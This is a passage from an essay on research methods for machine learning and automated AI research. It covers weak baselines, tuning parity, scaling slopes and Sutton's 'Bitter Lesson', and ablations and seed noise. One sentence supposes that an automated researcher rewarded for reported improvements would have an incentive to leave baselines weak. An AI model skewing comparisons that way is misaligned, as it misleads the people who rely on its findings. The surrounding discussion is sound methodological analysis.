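The team took the median attempt for each task. Across the 36 tasks, the baselines recovered a median of 95.5% of the gap and a mean of 85.7%. They matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks.

In 23 of the 180 attempts, the script crashed before writing any predictions, nearly always because of an ordinary bug. The medians exclude these attempts, which left three tasks with two or fewer scores. If each crash counts as zero, the mean falls to 79.6% and the median stays at 95.5%. A crash is at least obvious, so a reviewer using the system could run it again.

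The 95.5% is easy to misread because it depends on how bad the trivial predictor is. On a task about the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor's typical error was 11.2 and the published method's was 0.254. A baseline that recovered 95.5% of that gap would have an error of about 0.75, roughly three times that of the published method. A chemist would probably not call that baseline nearly as good. The count of 12 tasks in 36 doesn't have this problem, because whether a baseline matches the published method doesn't depend on the trivial predictor's score.

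In every attempt, the model read the task's documentation, which stated the published score it had to beat for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. Seeing the score may have influenced how ambitious a method the model chose, but it couldn't keep adjusting until it reached the target, because each attempt allowed only one run. An audit found no script that used the published score. The model may also have seen some of the papers or datasets during training, and the team couldn't rule that out.

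The comparison with published scores had other flaws. Ellington's team didn't rerun the published methods, and for 13 tasks they compared a result on one split of the data with a published score that sometimes averaged several splits. The baselines weren't always simple, either. The instructions asked for "a reasonable baseline model", and of the 157 successful scripts, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, an older method that adds up many small decision trees, and 47 used PyTorch, a deep learning library. Some published methods had been tuned far more than the baselines. In one case, the team's target was the best of 488 configurations that the original researchers had tried.

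More computing time seemed to help a little. On nine tasks, only four of them from the main set, single attempts at a higher reasoning effort recovered a mean of 88% of the gap, while runs in which the model could revise its scripts for five hours recovered 96%. The difference was not statistically significant with so few tasks. In the longer runs, the model had also seen documentation with published scores, which it had not seen in the single attempts. It used those scores in two of the longer runs to estimate how it would do on the test.

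### How common weak baselines are

Much of this record comes from people who suspected that baselines were weak, and a re-evaluation that finds nothing wrong is less interesting to publish. The record may therefore make the problem look more common than it is. It is still good evidence that the failure keeps recurring, but a poor basis for estimating how often.

Ellington and colleagues chose their tasks without using any baseline results, so their 12 in 36 is closer to a rate, though it may not hold for the whole field. They included only supervised prediction tasks with public data. Simple methods may match new ones more easily on these tasks than on most, and teams that publish their data may be more careful than average.

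In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced a leading published model on each of 20 scientific benchmarks and recorded how the original researchers had set its hyperparameters. Seven teams had run an explicit search, three had tuned on validation data (data set aside for choosing settings), and ten had used fixed values. Fixed values aren't necessarily bad, but anyone who beats one of those ten models after a long hyperparameter search for a new method has not yet shown that the improvement came from the new idea rather than the tuning.

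Together these figures make the failure look common. It has persisted through several generations of technique since 2017, which supports the premise that general rules keep their value. It probably persists more because of incentives than ignorance, since a researcher who wants the new method to win has little reason to keep improving the baseline. An automated researcher would have the same incentive if its developer rewarded it for reporting improvements.

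### What equal tuning costs

Tuning two methods takes more compute than tuning one, and fully tuning either may be infeasible for large models. This is a serious objection for a researcher who can run only three experiments.

Researchers usually tune small models and carry the settings over to large ones. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size. One run at 1.2 billion parameters then uses as much compute as about 85 runs at 130 million, which is enough for a decent search on both methods. But the best settings may change with size, as the best learning rate usually does. Wen and colleagues re-tuned only the settings that had shifted, which were the learning rate for Muon and the learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size for AdamW.

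The arithmetic at the start also weakens the objection, since the first ten tries produce most of the improvement. In the experiment with Claude Opus 5, a useful baseline for ordinary prediction tasks took half an hour or less to run on four processors. An automated researcher could run one for almost every claim it reads, though not for claims about training large language models.

A harder problem is that "equal" tuning has no single meaning. Suppose two methods have the same average score across settings, but one is twice as sensitive to its settings, with a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 0.5. With one try each they tie on average, but with 100 tries each the more sensitive method wins by about 1.25 points. That lead is real, but it doesn't help someone who can run only one try. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer until no single change helped by more than a fixed amount,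 rather than counting tries. That is probably the better standard for finding which method is best in principle, but a researcher with little compute would also want to know which method does well with hardly any tuning.

### Gains that survive tuning

It would be a mistake to conclude that most progress is really just tuning. Zhong and colleagues tested this directly by giving Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, eight graphics chips and 12 hours to improve a published model. Claude could change anything in one condition, while in the other it had the same budget but could only search over the published model's existing hyperparameters, which in effect gave a well-tuned baseline.

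| Benchmark | Baseline settings in the source paper | Gain from search only | Average gain with no restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomical events) | Tuned on validation data | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | Fixed | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| TIDMAD (dark matter signals) | Fixed | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Searched | 1.4% | 11.6% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Searched | 4.3% | 45.9% |
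| PFDelta (power grids) | Searched | 4.6% | 47.9% |

Search alone achieved a little under half of the unrestricted gain on the first three benchmarks and about a tenth of it on the last three. The unrestricted results on PFDelta varied a lot between runs, but even the worst of the four, at 29.4%, was far above what tuning achieved. The best result there came mainly from a change to the training objective, which the model based on the quantity that the benchmark measures. Searching over the old settings could not have found this change. The six benchmarks were chosen to span small and large gains, so the proportions are weak evidence about research in general.

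Mars-Bench is a more awkward example, because the original researchers had searched over their settings but still had a weak baseline, having tuned the wrong model. Much of the gain came from replacing the object detector RetinaNet with Faster R-CNN, which is two years older. A researcher who compared a new detector with tuned RetinaNet could have reported a large gain, even though a network from 2015 would have given one too.

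The table also suggests that already-tuned baselines can benefit from more tuning. A new search added 1.4% to 4.6% on the three benchmarks where the original researchers had already run one, about as much as on the two where they had used fixed values. Five benchmarks can't establish much, but they don't support assuming that a baseline is well tuned because the original researchers tuned it.

### Which baseline, and which settings to search

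The rule to give both methods a comparable chance has lasted, but researchers still have to choose the baseline and the range of settings to search.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. In the optimizer comparison, Muon and SOAP beat AdamW by about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters, but neither was significantly faster than NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW. A paper could therefore claim a modest gain or almost none, depending on which of the two it used as its baseline. Kimi K2, a large language model, was trained with a variant of Muon, and if other developers also switch to Muon, beating AdamW will mean very little.

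The range of settings tested can matter as much. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), another careful comparison from the same month, tuned optimizers at 124 and 210 million parameters and extrapolated to 583 and 720 million. It ranks MARS above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. They attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, because the other comparison did its most extensive tuning with small batches, which favor methods like MARS. The learning rates in the larger experiments also differed, at 0.001 to 0.002 in one study and 0.004 to 0.008 in the other. Both teams tried to tune the baselines as hard as the new methods, but that rule doesn't specify which settings to try.

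Even a well-tuned baseline can give a misleading comparison if another part of the training setup is faulty. Sophia's developers tuned the learning rate of AdamW, the baseline for their new optimizer. But their software didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia on models below half a billion parameters.

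A researcher can catch some of these problems without knowing the latest results. If the best value lies at the edge of the range she searched, she should widen the range. This advice is as durable as the rule itself. For both Lion and Kron, a search over weight decay that stopped at 0.2 would have found the best value at the top of the range, a sign that she should try higher values. She has no similar check for whether a better baseline exists.

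An automated researcher may already know many of the standard methods from its training data. When Ellington and colleagues withheld the text of the original papers but still provided the tasks' training data, the median share of the gap that Claude Opus 5 recovered on nine tasks fell only from 88% to 82%. But on the finger force task, its baselines recovered only 15% of the gap when it had the full text of the paper but no instruction to build a separate predictor for each person and each direction of movement. In the main experiment, where the documentation included that instruction, its baselines slightly beat the published method.

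## Preferring methods that improve with scale

Careful tuning makes a comparison fair at the size where the researcher runs it, but it doesn't reveal which method would win with a thousand times more compute. Researchers often fill this gap by preferring methods that keep improving as compute grows. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, made the best-known case for this preference in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). His argument runs as follows:

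1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so massively more of it becomes available in slightly longer than a typical research project takes.
2. Building human knowledge of a subject into a system helps at first, but the gains level off, and the added complexity can hold back further progress.
3. General methods that can use extra computation, above all search and learning, eventually overtake the systems with built-in knowledge.
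4. Researchers should therefore favor search and learning over building in what they already know.

His evidence is historical. In 1997 a chess program based on massive, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, with learning from self-play as an important addition. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers eventually replaced their hand-designed edge and shape detectors with neural networks.

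Sutton chose these four fields knowing how they had turned out, and he lists no general methods that researchers scaled up without success. He also concedes in his second premise that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, so a researcher who needs a result within a year may be right to use it. How far ahead she should look depends on how quickly she will get more compute.

### Comparing slopes

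The heuristic "favor learning" is too vague to help a researcher choose between two optimizers, because both serve learning. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats scaling laws as a way to quantify Sutton's lesson and notes that better architectures and training algorithms have steeper scaling curves. The researcher should therefore compare the slopes of these curves as well as single scores.

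Suppose method A has a loss of $1.0\,C^{-0.05}$ and method B has a loss of $1.2\,C^{-0.07}$, where $C$ is compute in arbitrary units. B starts out worse but improves faster.

| Compute | Loss of A | Loss of B | Compute A needs to match B, relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| 9,100 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 6.6 |

A researcher who tests both methods only at $C = 100$ finds that B's loss is 9% higher and drops it. The curves cross near 9,100, and at a million B's loss is 9% lower. The last column comes from setting the two losses equal and solving for A's compute, which gives

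$$g(C) = \left(\frac{1.0}{1.2}\right)^{1/0.05} C^{\,0.07/0.05 - 1} \approx 0.026\,C^{0.4}.$$

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies B's relative efficiency by about 2.5, so "B is six times as efficient" is true at one scale and badly wrong at another. A single figure would be enough only if the slopes were equal.

Adding runs at $C = 1$ and $C = 10$ to a run at $C = 100$ gives a rough estimate of a method's slope and uses only 11% more compute, before any tuning. A precise estimate is harder to get. Suppose she runs both methods at 10 and at 100, and chance differences between seeds shift each loss by about 0.5%. The true gap between the slopes is 0.02, and her estimate of it has a standard error of about 0.004. If she holds the losses at 100 fixed and allows two standard errors either way, the curves could cross anywhere from about $C = 2{,}300$ to $C = 290{,}000$. Running the smaller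 test at 1 instead of 10 would halve the standard error, provided that models that small still follow the same curve.

Tuning can distort the slope too, as the fixed warmup did in the 2020 scaling study. The choice of formula also matters because real loss curves flatten towards a floor that nobody can observe directly. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) compares how well formulas fitted to runs with less data predict runs with more. On one collection of language model runs, the errors of five formulas ranged from 0.024 to 0.128. The two least accurate formulas were the most accurate on another collection. A fitted slope is therefore a decent reason to test a method at larger scale, but a poor basis for predicting its score at ten thousand times the compute.

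### How much progress depends on scale

Slopes would not matter to the choice of method if they were all about the same, since one small test would then rank the methods correctly at every size. Some evidence suggests that slopes are similar. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found regular power laws in several areas of deep learning, and later researchers cite it as showing that slopes change little between architectures. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from historical models that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When that study allowed slopes to change over time, the effect of those changes was negligible.

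Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain in small-scale experiments and couldn't find most of it. They trained small language models, swapped one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, together gave a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Adding generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total to about 76.

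They then trained each family of models at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. An older Transformer design, without four of the improvements made since 2017, had almost the same scaling slope as the modern one.

Extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 gave a total gain of about 3,360. The switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and the revised split between model size and data for another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, those two changes make up 88% of the total. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of about 6.5, which might come from better data, untested smaller innovations, or errors in the slopes.

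Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a long way. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and training it at 20 tokens per parameter would take about $10^{17}$ operations. The 2023 figure is $1.3 \times 10^{22}$, so the curves have to stay straight for roughly five more powers of ten. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the slopes by 25% in each direction, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain. They also admit that unusually good hyperparameters could narrow the gap. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so the LSTM may be another undertuned baseline, which would explain part of its shallow slope.

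Even so, their experiments are better suited to this question than the historical record. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so an advantage that grows with compute also grows with time. Anyone fitting a statistical model to past results can easily attribute the effect of compute to the passage of time.

The finding about the older Transformer may be the most useful one for a researcher with thirty ideas. Four well-known improvements barely changed the slope, so most of her ideas probably won't either, and she can rank them tolerably well by testing each at one small size. There are exceptions, such as the optimizer speed-ups that Wen and colleagues saw shrink as models grew. She should save multi-size tests for ideas that change the architecture or how a project divides its compute.

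Unlike the method in the invented example, the Transformer was already ahead of the LSTM at small scale, so researchers running a small test would have undervalued it but not rejected it. Gundlach and colleagues say that some methods might hurt small models and help large ones, but they don't identify one. If such methods exist, they would be hard to find in published papers, since researchers would have discarded most of them after the first test.

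Limited compute could therefore hold back an automated researcher's discoveries as well as its use of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the use problem with an extreme case,

$$P = \min(A, T) \cdot T,$$

where $P$ is capability, $A$ the quality of the algorithms and $T$ training compute. If both start at 10, raising $A$ to 100 achieves nothing until $T$ rises as well.

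### What to scale

The rule also doesn't specify what to scale. By 2022 the accepted answer had already changed from mainly model size to both model size and data.

Attention then moved to reinforcement learning and to inference, the computation that a model does while answering. The AI news site Transformer reported an estimate by the research group Epoch that GPT-5 used less compute for pretraining, the initial training on text, than its predecessor did. The reasons were that data centers take time to build and that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. By one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the shift to models that reason at length before answering improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, although these models cost much more to run.

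So the accepted answer changed at least twice between 2020 and 2025, and the 2022 advice would have been a poor guide by the end of that period. The broader preference for methods that make good use of additional compute held up through each change, but it was less useful than that record suggests because researchers couldn't use it to predict which change was coming.

Scaling a new quantity may also bring the same diminishing returns as scaling the old one. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) considers a popular model in which inference compute multiplies the effect of training compute. Doubling one while halving the other leaves performance unchanged, so exponential growth in inference compute has the same diminishing returns. The paper acknowledges that inference might turn out to be fundamentally different.

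### Brooks on human ingenuity

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the convolutional networks behind the success in image recognition had human knowledge built in. Their designers had arranged the first layers so that the network treats an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. He thought that making a network learn this from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

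Sutton's own essay had allowed for convolution and "certain kinds of invariances," so the two differ over how much structure to build in. Later experience favored building in less. A vision researcher quoted on the blog New Savanna recalls spending months hand-crafting architectural assumptions, until a simple system with far more pretraining compute "obliterated" his approach in early 2021. This is only one person's account, but it is consistent with Sutton's view.

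Brooks's broader complaint was that people had moved human effort, rather than eliminated it, by labeling huge datasets, designing a network for each problem, and building specialized chips. This is true, but Sutton objected only to putting conclusions about the subject into the system. A better training procedure can keep improving results as compute grows, whereas a hand-written account of how chess players think probably can't. Datasets are a harder case, because labels contain human conclusions.

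As a compromise, one reader of Brooks's post suggested encoding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. It isn't obvious in advance which assumptions do this. Training models of several sizes with and without an assumption would help show whether it does, since a harmful one should improve small models and hold back large ones.

Brooks also objected that training was becoming too expensive for universities and that Moore's law was slowing. Sutton's first premise is that compute keeps getting cheaper, so this objection is more fundamental than the others.

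### Falling returns

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the AI researcher Sara Hooker, revisits the old debate about whether bigger is always better. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. In one of her two main examples, Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many. In the other, which Dubach recounts in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to a public leaderboard and found a systematic pattern of smaller models beating much larger ones.

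These comparisons are a strong argument against judging a model by its size, but weaker evidence about the returns to compute. A small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. The winners are also newer than the losers, so each comparison mixes a change of size with several years of better methods. In the example above, we cannot infer either slope from a low point on B's curve and a high point on A's. A better test would be to train models of several sizes with the newer model's recipe and see whether the larger ones still do better.

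The returns to compute are poor in absolute terms. *The Race to Efficiency* (2025) works through a scaling law with an exponent of 0.048, under which cutting the loss from 1.0 to 0.68 takes about 3,000 times as much compute unless efficiency improves. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, an increase that would look like failure in most other fields.

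Slow returns don't by themselves make the rule wrong, because the rule is about which method to prefer. In the worked example, ten times as much compute lowers A's loss by 11% and B's by 15%. Both improvements are disappointing, but B is still the better choice for anyone who will have enough compute. However, if returns became so poor that developers stopped buying more compute, they might never reach the point where B overtakes A. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon.

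### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many people cite "The Bitter Lesson" as a reason to scale up language models, but Sutton is unsure that they fit it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he said that language models clearly use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and that the supply of internet text is limited. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, as happened to earlier methods that relied on built-in human knowledge.

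Patel's best answer was that the two approaches can be combined in stages. Future systems might learn mostly from experience but still start from a language model, because a model that already gets some answers right gives reinforcement learning something to reward. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning how the world behaves. He agreed that starting from human knowledge needn't be bad in principle, but said it always had been in practice. His explanation, which he called speculation, was that researchers get locked into it.

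Patel's answer seems the better guide to choosing experiments, since it at least comes with a working example. For research taste, though, the disagreement matters more than who is right, because Sutton, who formulated the lesson, and many of its followers reach opposite conclusions about the most important method in the field. Text from the internet is both data for a general learning method and a store of human knowledge, and the rule doesn't specify which description applies. An automated researcher that had memorized Sutton's essay would face the same ambiguity.

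### Does the rule need cheaper compute?

Sutton called the falling cost of computation the "ultimate reason" for his lesson. *Slowdown After 2028* reports that the raw compute of the leading training systems grows about 3.55-fold a year, while the compute that a dollar buys grows only about 1.39-fold, so spending must grow about 2.55-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper compute accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in raw compute.

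This partly answers Brooks, since developers got far more compute even though hardware was improving slowly. It also makes future growth in compute less certain, because spending can't grow 2.55-fold a year for long. In the worked example, a researcher whose budget is 100 units needs 91 times as much compute to reach the crossing. At the recent rate of growth she would wait about three and a half years. If spending stopped rising and only prices improved, she would wait almost fourteen, and by then someone would probably have replaced both methods.

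The preference for general methods over built-in knowledge therefore depends on compute continuing to grow, whether through cheaper chips or other means. The preference may also look more general in the historical record than it is. "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that favor large scale because they were scaling up compute. If budgets had stayed flat, they might have looked for methods that work well at small scale and found plenty.

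The advice to compare methods at the scale where they will be used looks lasting, because it doesn't depend on models continuing to grow. A developer with a fixed budget still tests ideas on models much smaller than the final one, so it still matters whether a method's advantage grows or shrinks with size. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) makes the related point that even if increases in scale slow down, the most capable models will probably be those that use large amounts of compute effectively. A researcher who works only with small models, for users who will also run small models, should ignore how the methods scale and pick the one that scores better at that size.

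### What language models choose

There is some early evidence about whether AI systems already lean towards scale when they choose research. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gave eight language models 80 choices based on 19 machine learning papers. Each model read a project's goal and results, then picked one of two next steps, one recommended by the project's own researchers and the other taken from a similar paper. Every choice appeared twice, with the order reversed, to separate a real preference from a habit of picking the first option.

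The models agreed with the original researchers in both orders on 45% to 67.5% of the choices. They picked the alternative in both orders on 15% to 36.2%, for a total of 169 consistent disagreements. Most of these persisted when the prompt changed. Trehan and Chopra sorted the options into five categories and found a recurring shift towards scaling and generalization. In 47 disagreements, the researchers had recommended a direction from another category and a model chose a scaling direction instead. The reverse happened in only nine.

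This imbalance may not reflect a strong preference, because Trehan and Chopra warn that their counts don't adjust for how often each kind of choice was available. If the original researchers seldom recommended scaling and the alternatives often involved it, a model choosing at random would produce the same imbalance. The 169 disagreements also come from only 45 choices, and several models often disagreed on the same one. For instance, the 12 shifts from applications to scaling could come from as few as two choices.

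The category is also broader than Sutton's rule, since it includes testing an existing method across sizes, subjects, settings or difficult conditions. In one case, the researchers behind a fine-tuning method wanted to build it into existing software, and Gemini 3 Pro chose the same option. GPT-5.2 Pro dismissed the software work as engineering and chose to test whether the method generalized and scaled. That would be a sensible way to learn how the method's performance changes with scale, but a researcher who can run only three experiments would use up too many of them by routinely making this choice. Nobody ran both options, and the original researchers' recommendation is only a point of comparison, so neither choice is known to be right.

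## Checking ablations and measuring noise

Most new methods combine several changes. A researcher may know that a method beats a well-tuned baseline, and even that its lead grows with scale, without knowing which change produces the lead. Ablations are the usual way to find out. If she skips them and reuses the whole method in her next project, she may waste compute on parts that do nothing. She also needs to know how much scores vary by chance, because one part usually contributes less than the whole method, so its effect is easier to confuse with luck.

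### What removing a part measures

Suppose a method adds two parts, A and B, to a base model.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Base | 70.0 |
| Base with A | 70.2 |
| Base with B | 70.3 |
| Base with both | 74.0 |

Removing A from the full method costs 3.7 points, and removing B costs 3.8. These losses add up to 7.5, although the whole method gains only 4 points. Adding each part to the base on its own gives the opposite impression, with gains of 0.2 and 0.3 that add up to 0.5. The other 3.5 points come from having both parts together:

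$$74 - 70.2 - 70.3 + 70 = 3.5.$$

Statisticians call this an interaction, and it belongs to neither part alone. She could still divide the credit by averaging each part's gain over the two orders of adding them. A then gets 1.95 points and B gets 2.05, which add up to the right total. But this split is only a bookkeeping convention and doesn't predict what a part would gain by itself, since B alone gains 0.3 points.

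Removing one part at a time correctly shows whether she can drop that part from the finished method, and here she can't drop either. Single removals mislead when two parts do the same job. If A and B each scored 73.9 alone, removing either one would lower the score by 0.1, and she might wrongly conclude that both were useless. With two parts, she can catch this mistake by checking the baseline score. With more parts, single removals leave most combinations untested, since $k$ parts can be on or off in $2^k$ ways.

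An ablation's result also depends on what she measures. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs ablations on biologists' code for modelling cells, and includes an ablation of the agent itself. Without the feature that gives each experiment its own copy of the code, the agent succeeded just as often but took 78.5 minutes instead of 45.2, so measuring only the success rate would have missed the feature's effect.

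If she tuned the learning rate for the full method, a version with a part missing may also do badly because that rate no longer suits it. As with an untuned baseline, the remedy is to tune that version too.

Even a careful ablation doesn't explain why a part works. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) gives the example of batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors said that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the way those signals change as the network learns. Lipton and Steinhardt objected that the inventors never defined the term precisely and that later work suggested the explanation might be wrong, yet other papers had repeated it as fact. Removing batch normalization would have shown how much it helped, but it wouldn't have tested the explanation, because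 people who believed the explanation and people who doubted it both expected the technique to help.

### Credit for the wrong part

Lipton and Steinhardt's essay is no longer recent, but its main complaint about experiments is still familiar. Researchers too often proposed many changes without proper ablations, and sometimes a single change was responsible for the whole improvement. Such a paper seems to contain more work than a paper with one change, even though its authors have done too little. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that peer reviewers encouraged this by rewarding technical novelty. They deliberately chose examples from well-established researchers and didn't count how often the problem occurred, so the essay is better evidence that the problem existed than that it was common.

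*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined why PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, outperformed an earlier one called TRPO. Both algorithms limit how far a system's behavior changes at each update, and researchers widely credited PPO's success to its way of doing this, known as clipping. But the standard PPO code also contained nine extras that the PPO paper mentioned only in passing or not at all, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. Engstrom's team tested both algorithms with and without extras of this kind on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, and trained at least 80 agents for each score.

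| Task | TRPO, no extras | PPO, no extras | TRPO with extras | PPO with extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1,030 | 806 |

Standard PPO beats standard TRPO by 501, 470 and 220 points (the last and first columns of scores). When both algorithms have the extras or both lack them, PPO's largest lead is 242 points, and it loses two of the six comparisons. Adding the extras raised the score every time, by 132 to 557 points.

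Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the choice of algorithm had little effect once they held the extras fixed. That conclusion is too strong for Humanoid, where PPO leads TRPO by 88 points without the extras and trails it by 224 with them. This interaction is much larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Part of TRPO's lead may come from tuning, though, because the team searched for the best combination of extras for TRPO but used the standard one for PPO.

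A researcher who believed that clipping explained PPO's success would use her three experiments to test new kinds of clipping. The table suggests that she should look at reward scaling and learning rates first.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Engstrom's team could train 80 agents per score because the tasks were small. Most researchers can do far fewer runs, so they need to know how many are enough.

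Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of scores between seeds and $\delta$ the true gain from a new part. If she runs each version with $n$ seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For the true gain to be two standard errors from zero, she needs

$$n = 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a gain of 0.5, that comes to eight seeds per version, or sixteen runs in all. The table shows what she gets from more or fewer runs, assuming scores follow a normal distribution and she knows $\sigma$.

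| Seeds per version | Standard error | Chance that the worse version looks better | Chance that the measured gain exceeds two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 24% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 8% | 28% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 2% | 50% |
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.2% | 80% |

Even with eight seeds per version, she has only a 50% chance of measuring a gain that exceeds the threshold, and she needs sixteen for an 80% chance. If she only wants to pick the better version, two seeds per version are enough to get it right 84% of the time. That is probably good enough for deciding what to try next, but not for a claim that other people will build on.

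The number of seeds needed grows with the square of the ratio of noise to gain. In the two-part example, measuring A's solo gain of 0.2 would take 50 seeds per version, but the interaction of 3.5 would be three and a half standard errors from zero after one run of each of the four versions. A researcher with a small budget should use single runs to look for large effects and accept that she won't learn much about small ones.

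Language models add a second kind of noise. They usually pick each word partly at random, so the same trained model can get a different score each time it is tested. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured this by running nine models 20 times on each of three mathematics benchmarks. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. One reason is that benchmarks can be very small. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hardware also affected scores, with one model's varying by up to 8% across five computing clusters.

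They then retested models whose developers had reported gains from reinforcement learning. Each average in this table comes from ten runs, and all the later models started from R1-Distill, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10% to 15%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR's gain held up on both exams. FastCuRL gained less on the newer exam, which Hochlehnert and colleagues took as a sign of overfitting to the older one. Repeated runs can't reveal overfitting because they only average out the luck in answering the same 30 questions, so testing on new questions is a separate check.

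These results don't show that reinforcement learning fails in general. The models were small, and several gained significantly when the training started from a base model instead of R1-Distill. The study retested finished models, so it doesn't measure how much scores would change if the developers repeated the training with new seeds, which would take much more compute than rerunning a test.

Between 2018 and 2025, researchers changed techniques but kept making the same mistakes about credit and noise, which supports the premise that general rules last. The arithmetic should hold for any method with several parts and random variation, but $\sigma$ is specific to a model and a benchmark, so researchers have to remeasure it when either changes.

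### AI systems as planners of ablations

An automated researcher will have to decide which ablations to run. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests this with two tasks. In the first, a language model reads each of 83 papers up to the end of the method section and proposes five ablations, which count as correct if the full paper reports them. In the second, the model reads each of 350 full conference submissions and proposes two missing ablations, which count as correct if a peer reviewer asked for them. Other language models decide by majority vote whether the proposed ablations match the reported or requested ones.

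In the updated results, the best system, which used GPT-5.4, found 52% of the target ablations in the first task and 37% in the second, or 45% on average. Ten doctoral students tried the first task on one paper each and did clearly better, scoring 0.66 to the model's 0.43 on a measure that combines the share of targets found with the share of proposals that were correct. Each student could pick a paper from a list of 15, so some may have picked one close to their own work.

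These scores may understate the model's ability, since a proposal can be good even if the original researchers never ran it, but the effect is probably small. When Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals on a separate set of papers, 58 matched the original ablations and only 7 of the other 47 were valuable. The automatic judging is a more serious worry because it agreed only moderately with human annotators. *AbGen* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that models trailed human experts at designing ablations, and that automated judges were unreliable at rating the quality of a design. Matching proposals to a known list is probably easier than rating their quality.

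The models were better at proposing removals than replacements. Their replacements were often different hyperparameter values instead of real alternatives to the component. A model can propose removals by listing the parts that the method section describes, but proposing a good replacement requires knowledge of what else could do the same job, and that knowledge goes out of date.

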